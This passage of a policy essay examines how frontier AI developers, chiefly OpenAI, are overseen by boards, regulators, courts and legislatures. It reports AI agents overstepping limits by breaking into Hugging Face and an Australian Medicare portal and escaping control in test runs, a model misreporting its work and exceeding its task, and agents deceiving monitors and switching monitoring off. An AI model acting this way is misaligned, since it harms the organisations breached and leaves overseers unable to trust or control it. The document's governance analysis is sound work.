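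In 2025, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because, he said, there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The board had tried to do so in 2023 and failed. Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman is evidence that the committee has since had some effect. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", that the committee's requests for information had also caused delays in many other cases, and that he had met no pushback.

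Kolter's testimony is first-hand evidence against the view that the committee is only decorative. It is also some evidence against the prediction that management will withhold information from a strict monitor, although Kolter could only testify about what he knew. If executives had successfully hidden a test result from him, he would still have thought they were cooperative. The public also doesn't know which models the committee delayed, or what changed before their release.

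It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the warnings that preceded the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents had been using an unauthorised message board since May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, shortly before the attack. When OpenAI disclosed its models' role, it said it would go over the matter with the committee after finishing its own review.

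Delaware's courts asked a similar question about Blue Bell and Boeing, where managers allegedly knew of dangers that the directors had no regular way of hearing about. OpenAI is better placed than either company because it has a committee to hear about such dangers. Minutes and briefing papers from May to July would show whether the warnings reached the committee.

The committee also depends on the staff who write its reports. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the central Preparedness team, which assessed severe risks, and moved senior members to other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and a spokesperson said that the leaders for each risk area all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). Even if the team still exists, a director needs to know whether those leaders can take a disagreement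 to the committee directly or only through Jain.

### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's account. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and was expected to build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

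Jain told reporters that OpenAI delayed the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done, KBC reported. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced.

Those researchers belong to the group that, on the superstakeholder argument, would be expected to push the company towards profit, since many OpenAI employees hold shares and holding back a flagship model is expensive. The case therefore counts against the claim that employees with shares will always favour a launch. It is easier to reconcile with the weaker claim that they will defend the company when its survival seems to be at stake, as it did in 2023, because delaying one model by some months does not threaten OpenAI's existence.

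Jain does not say in his published remarks who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, it would have been Altman or someone he had named, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The Safety and Security Committee could also have required it. The committee can halt a model even below the risk thresholds, which fits this case because Jain spoke of conduct, not a threshold. But no public evidence shows that the committee took part. The episode shows that an internal objection can stop a release at OpenAI, but this could have happened without any director's involvement.

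The timing also makes it hard to tell how strong the check was. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been unusually risky for the company then, so it may have had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold the model back. A better test would be a decision about a similarly flawed model when there had been no recent incident and a rival was about to launch.

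Outsiders rarely see such a test. The Wall Street Journal broke the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, and the committee's two formal requests for delay became public in court. OpenAI's staff or directors may have stopped other releases, and may have considered stopping some that went ahead. When a company holds a model back, it has no launch for which to publish a system card, so outsiders may have less evidence about that decision than they would about a release.

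## Can regulators detect a breach and punish it?

A regulator with a right to see a company's internal records could learn about release decisions that never become public. Most regulators now responsible for advanced AI have no routine right to see those records. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law on advanced AI, but only the EU's lets the regulator examine a model directly.

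California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) was the first of the three state laws. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) reuse most of its wording. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and added a Code of Practice in 2025, which gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta declined.

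| Law | What the developer publishes | What the authority gets in confidence | Can the authority inspect or test? | Start | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments with each new model | Reports of serious incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | The act gives no such power | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | The act gives no such power, but the state can require more reporting | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
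| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | Much the same | No, but a yearly outside auditor sees unredacted material | Ownership filing January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU, AI Act and code | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed to limit serious risks | Full safety framework; a report on each model; reports of serious incidents | Yes, both | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

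*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all of them. If so, a developer gains little by looking for a more lenient state.

### What the laws make easier to check

The state laws help establish which rule was in force. A large developer must publish its safety framework and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new text with a justification. But a company could change its rule the day before releasing a model, leaving outsiders to work from the old text for most of a month.

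A developer also breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework. With each new model it must summarise the risk assessments it made under the framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took. This requirement is relevant to the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI left its risk tiers out of recent system cards. If OpenAI's staff assigned Astra a tier, it is arguably a result of the assessment and belongs in the summary. OpenAI could answer that a summary need not repeat every label, and that Astra's card already gives the model's level under the older Preparedness Framework. A court might accept either argument, but only the Attorney General can bring the case.

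All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what it removed, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can ask for it later.

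None of the state laws sets a level of safety that a model has to reach. Each developer writes its own framework, so a developer that sets an easy standard and meets it has complied. The EU goes a little further, because developers that follow the code must explain in their model reports why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, and the European Commission can question that reasoning. However, the developers still propose the criteria.

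### How would the authority find out?

The Commission can start by demanding documents and information. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model, either through the kind of interface that customers use or by deeper technical means, including the source code. It can fine a developer up to the same 3% of turnover for ignoring a request, giving an incomplete or misleading answer, or refusing access, even if it never proves that the model was unsafe. These powers date only from 2 August 2026, so there is little experience of how the Commission will use them.

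SB 53 gives no comparable power to a Californian official who doubts a developer's account. The Attorney General can subpoena records under older, more general law, but he needs a reason to open an investigation. Under the deterrence condition discussed earlier, the chance of inspection, the chance of detection and the penalty together have to outweigh the gain from a breach. California has no fixed chance of inspection and depends largely on developers, employees and outsiders to report problems.

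The break-in at Hugging Face showed how little developers may have to report. California considered the hack to be below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger. But most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. A break-in that exposes another company's data will usually fall well short of that.

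One category of reportable incident requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. That sounds closer to the definition, although OpenAI could dispute that the agents deceived it or that the risk increased. The public can't check whether the company filed a report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests. The state will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from January 2027.

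Legislators chose the narrow definition. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments weakened the bill before it passed by limiting some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, removing risk assessments of internally used models from the public reports, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, now wants part of this reversed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's proposal to cover models still in training or testing and to make developers monitor them for break-ins at other organisations. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack although SB 53 did not require it to, and a less forthcoming company might not have.

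New York and Illinois will use the same definition of an incident but allow only 72 hours to report one. Under the EU's code, a developer has five days to report a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt. It is debatable whether that requirement would cover experimental models not yet on the market.

Illinois also relies on annual independent audits, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The auditor may read unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act, and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The audit covers procedural compliance well, but the auditor does not have to decide whether a model was safe enough to release.

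The state receives only a redacted copy of the audit report, even if it asks for more. The developer must keep the full version for as long as a model is in use and for five years afterwards, so the Attorney General might still obtain it through an investigation. Yearly audits are also too infrequent to keep up with releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and Astra in September, and had planned another model for October. A yearly auditor would have reviewed several releases at once, after newer models had already replaced some of them.

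Someone in government also has to understand the reports. California sends them to an agency that manages emergencies such as fires and earthquakes, and SB 53 appropriates no money for the work. Illinois has also chosen its emergency-management agency, while New York is placing a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Illinois and New York will both charge developers for the cost. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York department's powers to make and enforce rules as broad, so the new office may ask for much more than the act requires. None of the three laws sets a staffing level or requires the agency to employ people who can test a model.

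The European Commission has said its AI Office employs more than 125 people. Many work on policy, research and industry support, which would leave far fewer to examine a particular release. The Commission can appoint outside experts to help, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous model.

### What is the fine worth to the company?

The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was earning more than $40 billion a year, and in late September Axios put the figure near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Both figures are unaudited and project recent sales over a full year, but they are good enough to compare with the fines.

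| Maximum fine | Time to earn it at $40 billion a year | Time to earn it at $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million | 13 minutes | 8 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation, $3 million | 39 minutes | 23 minutes |
| EU, 3% of turnover | 11 days | 11 days |

A 3% EU fine would be $1.2 billion at the lower revenue figure and $2.1 billion at the higher one. But the Commission would base the fine on turnover in the previous financial year, which may be much smaller for a company growing this fast.

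If a company with $40 billion in annual revenue skipped a promised week of tests to release a model a week early, and the new model raised that week's revenue by 5%, the company would gain about $38 million. A fine of $1 million or $3 million would not deter it, even if the state were certain to find out. With a fine of $1.2 billion, the breach would stop being profitable once the overall chance of being caught exceeded about 3%. The 5% is invented, and the gain in profit would be smaller than the gain in revenue because serving more customers costs money. But the gain would have to be almost 40 times smaller before California's $1 million fine could deter the breach by itself.

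California's limit applies to each violation, so a prosecutor who proved many violations could ask for more. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so a misleading sentence repeated in a system card, a blog post and an interview might be one violation or three. By contrast, the Commission has to keep its fines proportionate, and a developer may reasonably expect to pay much less than the maximum.

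A breach can also have consequences beyond a fine. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a company with $40 billion in annual sales made a fifth of them in the EU, losing that market for a month would cost it about $670 million in sales. A court can order a company to change how it tests its models, which may delay every later release. A public finding against a company drives away customers and staff, and makes the next case easier to bring. OpenAI's two-week pause in training some of its models in August 2026, which no regulator had ordered, probably cost it more than SB 53's maximum fine. A company with a lot to lose in these ways may comply even where the fine is trivial, provided it thinks a breach would become known.

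### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026. At the end of the month he subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

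International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of breaching California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

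The first claim comes close to alleging a broken commitment, because it concerns whether OpenAI did what it told the public. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the Attorney General's office says that OpenAI assured the public its experiments took place under strict controls and constant oversight. In the complaint, as quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta writes that OpenAI in fact developed and tested models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". OpenAI admitted in August that before the break-in it did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. If it had promised constant oversight, that admission would be strong evidence against it. The state still has to show what OpenAI promised, when, and whether the promise covered these tests.

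The state also says that the Hugging Face attack was one of at least 80 incidents. According to the complaint, the number comes from OpenAI, which acknowledged to the state more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control while it was testing them. These are not 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders, and some may have been minor.

Bonta's office says it can't judge the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint, which The Vanguard USA quotes from the news site CyberScoop, says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material and "self-serving blog posts", along with a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders that covered some of the incidents in general terms. If that is accurate, the state's subpoenas produced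 little that it could not have read online. However, the state sued only about seven weeks after the September subpoena, and large companies often take months to hand over documents. OpenAI may also have had legal objections that the complaint does not mention.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical report and the independent report OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and its continuing contact with the Attorney General. Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar escapes within days of OpenAI. Those disclosures could matter to a judge deciding what counts as reasonable care, but they do not rebut the claim that OpenAI's own statements were misleading.

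Much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from OpenAI itself, which disclosed more than any other company. Suing OpenAI may lead other developers to conclude that publishing less is safer. Leniency for prompt disclosure would reduce that risk.

### Why the state used older laws

Neither of the two claims depends on SB 53, and the act's text suggests why. The Hugging Face attack apparently fell outside its incident rules. The act requires the safety framework to deal with risks from internal use, so the state could have argued that OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework. But it would then have had to win an argument about what OpenAI's wording required, and the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing risk tiers show how long such an argument can last.

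The remedies also differ. SB 53 provides only a civil penalty when a developer breaches its safety duties. In this case, the state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property it obtained through unfair competition, and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that the order would also require OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. A court that granted this would have to decide what safe testing means, a question the legislature avoided in SB 53.

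The state also asks for a $2,500 penalty from each defendant for every violation. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, the business it controls. The total could be below $1 million or far above it, depending on how the court counts violations. If it treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million customers, each would owe $2.5 billion.

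Federal law may also be less likely to override older laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. A general ban on deceiving customers might survive a federal law aimed at state AI rules, depending on that law's wording.

The disadvantage is that neither law was written for release decisions. The state has to recast a complaint about testing and monitoring as one about misleading statements or harm to the public. The first is harder to prove if the developer has made few promises, and the second if its models have not yet hurt anybody. The outcome of a nuisance claim is also hard to predict, because the judge has to weigh the harm against the social value of the conduct.

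Even if the state eventually loses, the lawsuit may bring out the dated records and testimony that outsiders have lacked. During a lawsuit, each side can normally demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can decide disputes about what a company must hand over. But a settlement might come first, as happened at Boeing, and leave much of the material private.

California's decision to sue is also evidence on whether a government can regulate strictly on its own when it has revenue at stake. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. California therefore had more to lose than any other state, yet it was the first to sue over the cyberattacks. Other states have taken smaller steps. *Attorney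 General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, announced a joint demand by 15 states for information about the break-in. At least eight states had also sued OpenAI, but over harm to ChatGPT's users.

### Federal inquiries and voluntary promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, is conducting an industry-wide inquiry. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that it covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The agency can compel companies to produce documents, and by examining several developers at once it can see whether one of them tests or monitors less than the rest.

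Under its general law against deceptive practices, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually cannot fine a company for a first misleading statement. Instead, it obtains an order that forbids the conduct, and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. These penalties can be large. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking a 2012 order about users' privacy. But seven years passed between the order and the penalty, and an AI developer might release dozens of models in that time.

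The federal government has also asked companies for promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

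In the deterrence condition, the legal penalty for breaking a promise of this kind is zero. Laws against deception may still give the promise some force. If a company told the public that an external auditor had approved its controls when none had, the FTC or a state could treat that as a misleading statement, and in California it might also violate SB 53. These laws would do little about a company that openly withdrew from the accord before its next release, because it would have deceived nobody.

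## What can legislatures find out?

A legislature can give a regulator stronger powers or question an AI developer directly. Few legislators have the time or training to examine a model, so their oversight depends heavily on how they learn that something may be wrong.

### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress oversees government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that help citizens and interest groups notice problems and complain, and it acts when they do.

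McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators tend to prefer responding to complaints ("fire alarms") to looking for violations themselves ("police patrols"), and that this is not necessarily neglect. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time examining conduct that turns out to be fine, and nobody thanks them for it. When they respond to a complaint, the person complaining has done most of the searching, and the legislators get the credit. Patrols are even less attractive because overseers can leave the work to one another.

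An alarm, which relies on complaints, works only if someone sees the breach, can speak about it and is believed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chances of these are 60%, 50% and 50%. The alarm then catches 15% of breaches (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5). A patrol that inspects one release in ten and spots half of the breaches in those releases catches only 5%, and costs the legislature more. But if the breach is a shortened test that only a few employees know about, the chance that a potential complainant sees it may be 10%. The alarm then catches 2.5% of such breaches, half as many as the patrol.

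Legislators also choose which complaints to respond to. Bellodi, in *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied 13 million public comments on proposed US regulations and found that members of Congress responded selectively. Legislators may therefore ignore an accurate complaint about an AI release if few voters care about it.

### What each instrument can reach

Legislators can write letters, hold hearings, compel a company to produce documents, and pass statutes. The table shows how far they can use each method to test the four claims in the statement "the release kept the commitment".

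| Instrument | The published rule was in force | The developer took the promised steps | The evidence is truthful and complete | The conclusion follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | The company can say which rule it applied | The company's word | The company's word | The company's argument |
| Hearing | The same, with follow-up questions | Testimony from people who were there | Testimony, with a risk of punishment for lying | Opinions of expert witnesses |
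| Compelled documents | Dated internal versions | Minutes, approvals and test logs | Records to compare with the public account | Raw material for experts |
| Statute | Can require publication of every version | Can require records and audits | Can punish false statements | Can set a standard or appoint a tester |

A letter from legislators has no legal force, so a company may ignore it or answer only the easy questions. A US congressional committee can issue a subpoena, which is a binding demand for documents or testimony, but issuing one normally requires the support of the committee's chair or a majority. Members of the minority party therefore usually have to rely on voluntary requests.

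Compelled documents are the most useful for examining a past release, because they can include dated internal records. A statute usually comes too late for that release, but it can require developers to keep the records that the next inquiry will need.

### The letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies had promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments. According to Fortune (2025), they had also promised to disclose whether outside bodies such as government institutes had taken part in testing.

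Journalists drew attention to the missing model card. Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company had not published one because the release was "experimental", and Fortune reported the apparent breach on 9 April. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release and a fuller one at the end of April.

In July, a member of the UK Parliament asked the government what assessment it had made of Google's compliance. In a written reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark said that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and that the UK's AI Security Institute was in discussions with the major developers. Neither statement is an assessment of what Google had done.

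On 29 August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of violating its commitments. The signatories asked for a specific timetable for publishing safety evaluations of future models. A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that the UK institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. Google also told the magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release.

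That last answer was the most informative, and a reporter obtained it, not Parliament. It is fairly credible because it doesn't make Google look good, and the institute could confirm it. Anyone could also compare the release date with the date of the card. It is less clear whether the delay broke the promise, since the Seoul text sets no deadline for publication. The signatories could reasonably reply that a safety report is little help to people already using the model. The text also calls for developers to assess risks before deployment, and Google may have done so privately. Checking that would have required internal records, which the signatories had no power to demand by open letter.

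### The Medicare portal

An Australian inquiry obtained more information, but its case was about how a developer disclosed an incident, not whether a release kept a commitment. The agent involved was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), while researching medical spending, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email about a day and a half later. The prime minister's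 office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reported that an Australian parliamentary inquiry into AI, already under way, had called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined. The company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened the hearing on 6 October with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

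The committee asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. Kwon answered that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, which was "not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's own email. If so, only OpenAI was in a position to report the breach, and it had the most reason to keep quiet. It waited four weeks after recording the incident before reporting it.

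Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI would now notify affected parties at once, even before it fully understood an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company had recently notified the state of New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours. Kwon's promise is a new stated commitment, and recipients of future notices can help check it if OpenAI also discloses when it discovered each breach.

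The best independent evidence came on 23 November, when the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. They show when OpenAI's notice arrived, what it contained and how slowly officials passed it on. Services Australia had also confirmed for itself that the portal had a vulnerability. But because the papers came from the government's files, not OpenAI's, they can't show who at OpenAI knew about the breach in August or why the company waited. OpenAI's statement that it found no evidence of access to patients' records is based on its own review, although investigators could check that statement against the portal's logs, if those are complete.

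Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach. Anthropic holds those transcripts, so the committee had to take the result largely on trust.

### Senator Hawley's investigation

On 9 September 2026, Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of the US Senate's disaster-management subcommittee, opened an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He sent OpenAI's Sam Altman 16 questions and asked him to provide, by 1 October, records of the company's policies, procedures and handling of rogue AI activity, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

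Hawley's main accusation was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. He cited an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), METR looked mainly at 7 to 13 July and did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. Hawley acknowledged this limit and gave it as a reason for requesting more evidence. He asked for the right kind, because dated internal messages could show when OpenAI knew.

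However, he asked for it by letter. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* quotes OpenAI's public response that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Neither side appears to have published any answers to the 16 questions. Outsiders can check parts of the story against METR's assessment, but not the accusation about what OpenAI knew.

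According to the same news report, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked that OpenAI give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. This could reveal more than Hawley's questions, because those agencies employ people who can judge whether the safeguards work.

Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail. He called for more public reporting of incidents and of how well safeguards work. Hawley argued that AI developers should be liable for harm in the same way as other manufacturers. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

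The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so they will control the committees and their subpoenas from 3 January 2027. They have promised to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. But *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects their promises, and many concern the chip maker Nvidia, whose chief executive resigned and returned within two weeks after President Trump lobbied its board. Investigating Nvidia may leave the committees less time to examine OpenAI's test logs.

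### Are hearings mostly display?

Legislators benefit from making memorable accusations at public hearings, even if no new facts emerge. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) observe that committees and their chairs can use oversight to look good to voters and interest groups. They also note that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring, which suggests that publicity is not their only aim.

Research on Congress gives some support to the more favourable view. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, describes oversight as both a symbol and a signal, and finds that Congress does it more often and in more ways than scholars had thought. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concludes that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on how agencies behave.

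These findings only partly apply to AI developers. Congress defines an agency's legal powers and sets its budget, so officials have good reason to respond to an unhappy committee. OpenAI does not depend on Congress in that way. It has more to fear from bad publicity, lost government contracts and new laws, and a hearing can make all three more likely.

The public apology at the Australian hearing was partly for show, but the hearing also produced an admission and a promise that outsiders can hold OpenAI to. The documents came from a senator's request to the government, which got less attention than the hearing but supplied better evidence. Hawley's hearing aired proposals, but there is no sign yet that it produced new facts from OpenAI's files. It is too early to dismiss it, because investigations can take years and private answers may still come out. The breach has also strengthened the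 Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027, though the hearing was only partly responsible.

### Who can explain the evidence to legislators?

A committee that obtained OpenAI's test logs would still need someone who could interpret them. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and now depends largely on its research and audit agencies, on witnesses such as Painter, and on experts elsewhere in government.

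The most relevant federal body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex. Congress has never formally authorised the centre. A draft bill of June 2026 would have authorised it, with $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Even with that authorisation, the centre would answer to a cabinet secretary, so a congressional committee could not count on its help if the administration favoured the developer.

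In November 2026, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus plans to assess the causes of AI failures using members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These contacts may provide quick advice, but those in industry are a weak source for checking whether companies have told the truth.

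Elaine Kamarck has proposed a Congressional Oversight Office as a more permanent solution, to give early warning of failures in federal agencies. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* presents it as a response to Congress's declining willingness to monitor agencies routinely. A similar office for AI could follow developers' releases between scandals, but it would need a legal right to their records to learn much more than the public knows.

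### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would fund less monitoring by Congress and require more by others. It would apply above the same computing threshold as the state laws. Its duties, which depend on the developer's size, include model cards, plans for managing severe risks, incident reports and independent audits.

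The bill would also have the government license private organisations to verify developers' work. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted this idea, says that both developers and verifiers would have to meet one standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and that a verifier could lose its licence if its work failed in practice. Someone outside the company would therefore have to judge whether its safeguards were adequate, not just whether it had followed procedures. "Adequate" is about as vague as "sufficiently minimize" in OpenAI's own framework, so the value of that judgement would depend on the verifiers' methods.

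According to PolicyRisk's unofficial summary, *FRONTIER Act*, the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom welcomes the bill but wants the government to be able to act earlier, when a verifier first finds a gap.

The most disputed part of the bill, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand. Illinois's yearly audit, for example, could survive if it proved stricter than the federal one. Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

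The bill's full revised text was still unpublished at the end of November. Obernolte had told Saxena that he hoped for a committee hearing that month and perhaps a December vote on a combined package (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

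## What does inside access let an outside evaluator conclude?

The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers would have to read records that legislators and the public can't see. A few outside evaluators already read such records because Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give them access. METR, the nonprofit whose president testified to the Senate, has used inside access to review Anthropic's risk reports since 2025.

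### Checking the procedure

Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, describe how an outsider could check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The company and the reviewer have to settle who does the review, what information she may use, how she judges compliance, how much she may publish, what the company does about her findings, and when the review takes place. For each choice, the paper offers a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option, so a company can start small. Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but warn of costs, leaks and damage to the company's reputation.

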